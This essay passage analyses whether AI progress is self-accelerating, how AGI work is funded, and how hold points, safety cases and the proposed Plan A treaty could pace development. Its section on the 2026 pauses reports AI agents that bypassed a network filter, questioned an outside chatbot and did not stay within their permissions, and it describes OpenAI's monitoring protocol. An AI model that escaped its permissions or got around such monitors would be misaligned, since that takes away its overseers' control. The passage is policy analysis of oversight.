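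Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The confidence interval fits either view. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

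METR's result is the strongest public evidence that the loop matters, but outsiders can't check much of it. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index and include unreleased Anthropic models. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could still see a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic says it withheld the key evidence because it might help competitors go faster.

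### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Even a real doubling of the pace doesn't mean that progress can sustain itself. If Yudkowsky's k is 0.5, each improvement leads to an average of 0.5 more, so every improvement that people and new chips contribute becomes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, counting the original. The pace eventually doubles, but it stays there only as long as people keep supplying more researchers and chips. Progress accelerates by itself only if k is greater than 1.

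Cunningham and colleagues estimate this strength by multiplying three numbers:

1. How much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort. This is λ/β in the model above. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. This is the least certain number.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put it at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency.

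The product exceeds 1 if each extra index point increases research effort by more than 1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%. The estimate of the actual increase compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a later model that scored 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the time of the first model, but by the time of the second, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point added about 9%. The strength of the loop is then 9/15 = 0.6, so the loop can't sustain itself, but it would make progress 2.5 times as fast in the long run.

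This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. One study listed by Cunningham and colleagues puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point.

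Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluding that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his case is that OpenAI's agents still complete only short pieces of research unaided. The lower survey figures give a similar answer, since 2 to 4% per point is about four to seven times too weak. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how far we believe engineers who say AI has made them more productive.

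Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's November report has weakened that argument. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In the simple model, a lasting speed-up of that size needs a strength of 1 − 1/1.72 ≈ 0.4. Naam's estimate implies 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed progress up by at most 25%. The 0.4 figure applies to one company and depends on METR's guess about how much of the increase AI caused. It could be too low if recent models have not yet had their full effect.

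All these estimates describe the past, and the feedback is probably getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What would show that the loop sustains itself

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest signal of an acceleration. But more chips or researchers could also cause that bend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, although the company kept adding computing power. A self-sustaining loop has to keep accelerating when those additions stop.

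A company could test this directly by giving its AI a fixed number of chips and no new ideas from people. Each AI would improve the software used to train its successor, and the company would record how long each doubling of efficiency took. If several doublings in a row each took less time than the one before, the loop would be sustaining itself over that range. If they took longer, the earlier acceleration must have depended on outside help.

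Such a test might take too long to serve as a warning. With λ − β at 0.1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling would be only 7% shorter, which is hard to distinguish from luck. The fifth would be about a quarter shorter than the first, but more than four years would have passed by the time it ended.

Measuring the most uncertain number in the calculation would be quicker. A company could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, give them equal computing power, and compare how much each group improved training efficiency. If the newer model scored one index point higher, the teams using it would need to produce about 15% more effective research to meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Results above that threshold for several models in a row would be strong evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining.

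Anthropic may already be near this threshold. Its staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports were literally accurate, Anthropic would meet the threshold as long as the internal model scored less than about 4.5 index points above Mythos 5 (ln 2 ÷ 0.154). But the reports came from informal polls and interviews, and people can feel twice as productive without finding twice as many improvements.

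The test should also include work outside software. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, while its other abilities improve slowly. That loop would be self-sustaining in one sense, but it might not lead to the greater-than-human intelligence that a plan for the Singularity aims at.

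## Who does the work and who pays

Until AI can sustain its own progress, the pace depends on how many people and chips someone pays for. Goertzel made this the theme of his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", which he later turned into an essay. He argued that the date depends on money and attention. Kurzweil derived his date of 2029 for human-level AI from trends, so he assumed that people would go on funding computing much as they had before. Someone could accept both dates, because Kurzweil was guessing what would happen, while Goertzel was guessing what could happen if a capable team got everything it needed.

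### The price of an "AGI toddler"

The blog post *what would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) budgets for ten AI developers, five infrastructure programmers, five roboticists, five people to build a virtual world, and eight for testing, administration and management. These 33 people would cost about $5 million a year, including hardware and an office. Goertzel bet that they could build an "AGI toddler" in five years for $25 million, though he allowed for anything from three to eight years. He would then teach the toddler and develop it further.

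This budget shows how far funding could move the date. Five years of work by 33 people is 165 person-years. At the time, Goertzel expected to have money for only a handful of full-time staff. A team of five would have needed 33 years, finishing in 2043. The calculation assumes that the work divides evenly and, more doubtfully, that 165 person-years is the right total.

Forecasts can also affect funding. Goertzel complained that an investor who read Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 would only start to take an interest around 2025. The World Economic Forum (2018) later printed Goertzel's own joking forecast that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday.

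In 2017 SingularityNET, a company Goertzel co-founded, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, more than he had asked for in 2010. It has not produced the toddler-level AI, but it was also building a marketplace for AI services, so this is not a clean test of his estimate.

### Whether more money brings the date forward

In March 2009, Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents mostly disagreed with Goertzel about money. When the researchers asked them to assume $100 billion in extra funding, the dates moved by only a few years, though some respondents read $1 billion because of a typing error.

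*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gives the respondents' reasons. Many thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Several expected massive funding to slow progress, because researchers would spend their time on administration and on making money. Several also preferred modest grants for many groups with different approaches to one crash programme. Goertzel's essay attributes this preference to the bulk of the respondents rather than to several. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports general scepticism about massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

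The respondents stood to gain from more funding, so their scepticism was probably sincere. But only 21 people responded, six of them doctoral students, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive.

Companies have since spent far more than the $100 billion in the survey. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion, although much of it pays for data centres that serve customers. Money seems to have helped more than the respondents expected, because neural networks improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power. Their worry about concentration is harder to dismiss, because most of the money has gone to closely related kinds of neural network. If these reach a limit, there will be few well-developed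 alternatives.

### A dozen people and a frontier model

Goertzel also suggested that a dozen well-funded people might be enough. Teams of that size have found some of the most important ideas in AI. In 2017, eight researchers working with Google designed the transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, and trained the larger version of it in three and a half days on eight chips.

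Turning the idea into a leading model took far more money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. That figure covers electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Buying the hardware in the first place cost about $800 million, or 32 times Goertzel's whole budget. Training costs for leading models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that rate the largest run would cost

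$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

by the start of 2027. People were a large expense too. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost, including their shares in the company.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, so Goertzel's $25 million would have lasted about 12 hours. Part of the spending was for running Claude for customers, which a research team would not have to do. A dozen people might still discover a much cheaper method, but planners cannot count on that, and the team would probably need a large company's chips to test it at full scale.

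### Forms of organisation

Donors can pay for work that nobody will buy, such as early research on whether a superhuman AI would be safe. The Singularity Institute and OpenAI both began this way. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions. An institute that depends on donors also tends to work on whatever a few wealthy people find convincing, and it may have to stop if those people lose interest.

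Dividing the money among many small teams protects against choosing the wrong approach. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) counted 72 active AGI projects, the largest with over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. But small budgets favour ideas that a team can test cheaply, and the best method may outperform the others only at a large scale. A funder could therefore give many teams small grants and then pay for large tests of the few ideas that do best.

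A company that sells each intermediate product can grow much larger, and its customers will notice if the product does not work. But the products that sell may not be the ones the next step needs. Goertzel estimated in 2010 that programmers had written perhaps 40% of his design, but they had mostly chosen parts that were useful in his company's commercial projects. OpenAI has felt similar pressure. Altman once called advertising a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), but OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Work on adverts may pay for research, but it does little to help build an automated researcher.

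Safe Superintelligence tries to avoid this distraction. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and reportedly had about 20 employees, so it resembles Goertzel's dozen with much more money. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to an unconfirmed report in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, $3 billion would last 24 days, but Safe Superintelligence has no customers to serve, so it can use nearly all its chips for research.

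Its main weakness is the lack of any public test along the way. Investors have to trust the founders' judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is two years or twenty years from its goal. Sutskever said in late 2025 that the company might release systems gradually after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

Governments can fund steps that have no buyer, and for far longer than most donors or investors would. But they usually have to justify the money with a grand goal and a target date, which makes it hard to admit later that the approach was wrong.

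### What past state programmes started with

People who want a government to build advanced AI often compare such a project with the Manhattan Project or the Human Genome Project. Japan's Fifth Generation project is closer in subject, and some AGI-09 respondents cited it as a warning.

| Programme | Aim | Approximate cost | Result | What scientists knew at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US, 1942–46) | Build an atomic bomb before Germany did | $2 billion | Two kinds of bomb within three years | How fission worked, and roughly how much material a bomb needed |
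| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–92) | Build computers that reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language | Over ¥50 billion ($400 million) | Fast parallel machines for logic, with almost no buyers | How to program simple inferences, but not how to get general reasoning from them |
| Human Genome Project (international, 1990–2003) | Read the three billion letters of human DNA | $2.7 billion | Finished two years early, with about 8% missing until 2022 | A working method, published in 1977, that was slow and expensive |
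| Human Brain Project (EU, 2013–23) | Simulate a human brain | €600 million | Brain atlases and shared research tools, but no simulated brain | Much about single neurons, but not which details a simulation needs |

The two successful projects began with the main scientific question largely settled. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and by 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb small enough for an aircraft might be possible. Biologists had already read the complete DNA of a virus in 1977, so they knew their method worked and mainly had to make it faster and cheaper.

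Japan's ministry of trade and industry committed its Fifth Generation computer project to one unproven idea, that machines able to perform huge numbers of logical inferences would reason intelligently. The engineers built machines with hundreds of processors but could not write down the common sense the machines needed. Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to run most of the software people wanted. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's programs free to anyone.

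The Manhattan Project's engineers did not know which method of producing bomb material would work, so they built plants for several at once. One large programme can therefore contain the variety that the AGI-09 respondents wanted, if its managers are willing to pay for work that may turn out to be unnecessary.

Four cases are weak evidence, especially since these four are remembered for their size. But they fit Project Hindsight's finding that directed effort works best once someone can state the problem. Training a larger model by a known method resembles the genome project, because developers have a small version that works and a fair idea of what more money will buy. Making a greater-than-human AI reliably safe is closer to the Fifth Generation, because nobody yet knows which approach can succeed. A government that wants to help with safety would do better to fund many approaches than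 to pick one and announce a completion date.

### Current state programmes

Goal 1 of Japan's Moonshot programme, which began in 2020, belongs partly to the post-human transition. It aims to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050, mainly through robots and virtual figures that people control from a distance. The target for 2030 is for one person to operate at least ten of these "avatars" on a single task as quickly and accurately as they could operate one. This is a good milestone because engineers can test it, and the technology would be useful in care work or disaster relief even if nobody reached the 2050 goal. But progress towards it would not show that anyone was close to overcoming the limits of the brain.

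President Trump started the US Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform so that AI can use them for research. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The order's deadlines include 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

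The order provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced investments of about $320 million, an amount the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally now spend in less than four hours. Genesis is designed to use AI from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the government contributes laboratories, data and problems while the companies pay for most of the AI. This may be a sensible division of labour, because the national laboratories hold data that no company could easily collect, but it leaves the government dependent on the companies for the most advanced models.

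Some writers want such programmes to be much more ambitious. Thiel has called for a return to a "definite future", and the novelist Neal Stephenson hoped that more projects like Apollo would restore people's confidence in technology. In reply to both, Virginia Postrel argued in Bloomberg View's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014) that if Apollo had that effect, the generation that grew up with it would be less gloomy about progress. In the 1960s, a majority of Americans thought the programme was worth its cost only in the month of the moon landing. She thinks people believed in the future because vaccines, air conditioning and better homes had already improved their lives. She also thinks they distrust grand plans whose costs fall on people who won't directly benefit.

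Postrel's argument is about public confidence, so it does not show that a crash programme would fail technically. Apollo reached the moon without steady majority support. But a plan for the Singularity would probably last longer than Apollo and frighten more people, and it would need successive governments to keep funding it. Benefits at each step, such as a new drug or a robot that helps someone at home, would make that easier.

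### How products pay for the next step

For now, most of the money comes from companies and their investors. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company published these figures before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

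According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic took in about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Much of the revenue comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, so sales of the product that speeds up Anthropic's own research also help pay for that research.

OpenAI's customers pay for a much smaller share of its costs. The table covers the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which draws on press reports of an investor presentation.

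| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | 48% |

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the Financial Times put OpenAI's operating loss higher, at $13.5 billion. Its annual revenue figures have also been unreliable. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. According to CNA, the company expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 but still expects to use another $40 billion in cash that year.

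Both companies depend on larger ones for data centres. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to Fitzgerald. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that in one quarter these four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated. Only Microsoft's operations generated enough cash to cover its spending, and the others had to use reserves or raise money.

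Some of the money that suppliers invest in AI companies also comes back to them as sales. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and sell it computing power, and both resell Claude while competing with it. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and three other companies put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside its IPO, and several of them make chips it needs. These arrangements can be good business if outside customers eventually pay, but an AI company could lose investors and suppliers together in one bad year.

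In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. But when PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies over the summer, none planned to reduce their AI budget. A fall in spending could delay any step that needs far more computing power than the one before, even if the science was ready, though it would not end AI research.

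### What a company would lose by stopping

AI companies have to book computing power years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. Tully counts seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion in Anthropic's original filing. Of that total, 70% is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the chips. The November version of the filing gives a broader total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months.

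At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than those payments. If it stopped training new models for a year and lost half its revenue to rivals with better ones, it would have $34 billion to set against the $69.8 billion, leaving a gap of about $36 billion before salaries and other costs. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised roughly another $105 billion from the IPO and the accompanying investment, so it could afford such a year. But it could not pay the full $441 billion from its savings and would need steady revenue for most of the following decade.

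The company could also keep using the chips during a pause to run its existing models or do safety research. If it leased them to a competitor instead, it would recover some of its costs, but the competitor might train a new model on them.

Short pauses are possible. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A longer pause would conflict with the business plan Anthropic has described to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the plan rests on recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

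On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a stronger promise. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic's voting rules give him some room to keep this promise. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders can't vote out the founders for pausing. But they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the wealth of the employees and founders who decide whether to continue.

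## When to go on, wait or stop

A company that would lose customers and investors by pausing is badly placed to decide during an emergency whether it should pause. Planners can settle part of that decision earlier by including hold points, where work stops until it meets a stated condition. The term comes from engineering. On many building sites, the contractor may not pour concrete around steel bars until an inspector has approved them, because nobody can check the steel afterwards.

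### What makes a hold point work

The inspector's hold works because the drawings specify the steel in advance, the inspector knows how to read them, and the contractor needs the inspector's signature to continue. If any one of these is missing, the hold becomes a formality. If a company promises to stop when the risks are "unacceptable" but doesn't define the word, its managers can decide at the time what they will accept. If an outside expert has no power to stop the work, the company can ignore the expert's objections.

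In 1974, biologists paused certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, after a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to wait until a conference could assess the dangers. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines the following year. The pause probably held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and none owed hundreds of billions of dollars for equipment.

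Some safety-critical industries require a safety case before work can continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces AI safety cases back to these industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases, and a platform could not operate until the regulator had accepted its case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so if its tests found no danger, it would also have to show that they could have found one.

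The reliability of a safety case depends on people's judgement. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had missed the hazard, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe. An AI company that has released ten models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the eleventh.

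### Protective technology first

A hold point also needs somebody to work on whatever is missing, or the danger will be the same when the wait ends. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He doubted that people could prevent a technology forever while science continued, but he thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many governments could build such weapons. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan put AI before nanotechnology for similar reasons.

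Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to develop protective technologies now, including mathematically verified software, secure hardware, defences against pandemics, and more reliable supplies of food and other basics. In a comment collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says he has no idea whether superintelligence will arrive around 2030 or AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology, but that these projects are worthwhile either way. Mowshowitz, who collected the comment, agrees but doubts they would be enough against a superintelligence.

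Some protective technology would make later hold points possible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants a US government centre and the AI industry to develop verification tools together. Such tools could show a rival government what a data centre is being used for. Without them, neither side could tell whether the other had stopped.

However, protective work is often hard to separate from dangerous work. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them more obedient but also far easier to sell. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could search for alignment methods only because they were already capable researchers. A planner who wants AI to help with safety therefore has to allow some progress in AI first, and decide in advance how much.

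### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies wrote hold points into their policies before they needed them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development if safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

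A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops by itself, a less careful one takes the lead. But if two evenly matched companies both follow the new rule, neither ever has a significant lead, so neither ever stops. Whether a company stops therefore depends on the competition instead of the danger, and a pause is most likely to be needed when the race is close.

OpenAI paused several times. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes suspending internal access to a model that had failed in new ways during long tasks. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains the pauses that followed the attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical"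 threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The last row of the table comes from press reports in September, including one by the Press Trust of India.

| Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for restarting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions by a long-running model | Internal access to the model | New tests, better alignment, and monitoring of whole tasks | Limited access restored by 20 July |
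| The Hugging Face attack in July | Research runs in which top models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stronger isolation, checked run by run | Many Astra runs still paused on 18 August |
| The attack and the early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| The same two developments | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs first, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
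| An agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot | All other training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | A newer model released in November |

OpenAI's best hold point is a small one. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The rule specifies who decides, sets a time limit, and favours stopping when staff are unsure. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use. The rule's weakness is speed, because a lot can happen in an hour when agents work much faster than people.

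The conditions for restarting the largest run were much vaguer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" but published no score that the smaller models had to reach. It restarted the run ten days after that announcement. The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI, which wanted the run, judged it, and outsiders had no preset standard to check it against.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This was a real hold, since OpenAI gave up a nearly ready product. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or two for a newer model.

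The pause that OpenAI announced in September also seems to have had a limited effect on its research. The median researcher's daily use of agents still quadrupled between mid-August and October. Either OpenAI lifted the pause on tool use fairly quickly, or its researchers switched to models it didn't cover.

In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. OpenAI has since proposed making a safety case a condition for continuing frontier training. That would be a stronger hold point than any in the table, provided someone outside the company could reject the case.

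### The steps of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to build a whole strategy around hold points. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes it, at its simplest, as an arms control deal that lets the United States and China take time over safety without either worrying that the other will race ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it. In the project's story, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

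The steps are roughly these:

1. In 2029, the two governments declare where their AI chips are and halt new training for about six months.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other.
3. AI companies start training again but have to make nearly all their research public.
4. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate.
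5. In the mid-2030s, they hold at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, if they are certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Work on superintelligence follows when the AIs judge it safe.

The chips make enforcement possible. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Other countries would join as observers with little say, in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

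The plan would slow progress in algorithms much more than progress in hardware. Research would take place in special data centres, where anyone could buy computing time, run experiments or ask to see the results. Companies would have much less reason to race, since they could not keep new algorithms to themselves. The openness would also help secret projects, and the planners estimate very roughly that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to these projects. They accept this because they consider bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects, and they want outside experts to be able to find the mistakes in a safety case.

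Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI, would stay secret. The planners limit the data leaving a research site to about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, copying out 1,000 terabytes of weights would take about 32 years, but 10 terabytes only about four months. Protecting smaller models therefore depends on somebody noticing the theft, and the planners want a public record of everything that leaves.

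The safety case for the hold in the mid-2030s depends on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. It doesn't assume that the AIs are trustworthy. The planners accept that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so they stop before building one.

If either side breaks the deal, the other is supposed to destroy the violator's computers, an arrangement the planners call "mutually assured compute destruction". China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, each within the rival's reach, and the chips would need regular permission from the other side to keep running.

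### How long to wait

Plan A could stop at the first step and wait as long as necessary. Plan A calls a full shutdown "Plan S" and is somewhat sympathetic to it, but predicts that it would collapse within about a decade. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips might also be enough to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over ten years. Better hardware and algorithms would eventually let a university's computer do what now takes a giant data centre.

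*Introducing Plan A* adds that the risk from AI falls as people wait, while the risk of something else going wrong builds up. We can turn this into a rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe at present, and each year of waiting brings a 2% chance of a war or a broken agreement that would be just as bad. Going ahead now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. If another year of research would lower the risk from AI to 17%, waiting gives

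0.98 × 0.83 ≈ 81%

and is slightly better. If it would only lower the risk to 19%, waiting gives 0.98 × 0.81 ≈ 79%, and it would be better to go ahead. In this example, a year's research has to remove about 1.6 percentage points of risk to be worth the wait.

The rule covers only the next year, so following it could end a wait just before a breakthrough. It also requires more precise estimates than anyone has. But it shows why "wait until it is safe" is an incomplete condition. A planner has to compare the remaining danger with the danger of waiting, and keep checking whether the research is still progressing.

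### Objections to Plan A

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan would make a broken agreement far more dangerous. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while governments held back the software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra computing power would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). Delays in training and testing might prevent anything that quick, but a much slower explosion could still leave governments too little time to respond.

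Davidson also doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy computers. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between losing much of both economies and joining the race. By 2040, China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%, a ratio of about 1 to 2. After the destruction, each country would have only what it had in storage, and the ratio would be 1 to 10, so carrying out the threat would hurt China more than the United States.

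He suggests that letting reliable AI systems attack the data centres without human approval might fix this, since automation would make the threat more believable. But *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite a first strike or be destroyed quickly after a false alarm. Automation would make such a false alarm more dangerous.

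Davidson would rather freeze the growth of computing power first and let software improve slowly. This might make the AIs harder to supervise, because developers could come to rely on systems that do not reason in readable words. But if this went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas destroying thousands of existing data centres would be very hard. Forethought presents this preference as tentative, and Davidson is sympathetic to the plan as a whole.

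Other critics consider the politics unrealistic. One commentator quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China would accept equality with the United States but never a deal that locked in American superiority. The AI engineer Kyle Corbitt can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is easy for the United States to attack. A reader of the project's announcement asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave the companies in private hands.

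Naam thinks the plan would lead to authoritarianism, although he accepts that it is meant to prevent that. He argues that the restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, compares the plan to the worst kinds of central planning. He would rather proceed by trial and error, except with a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He also thinks the planners underestimate how often states have abused their power.

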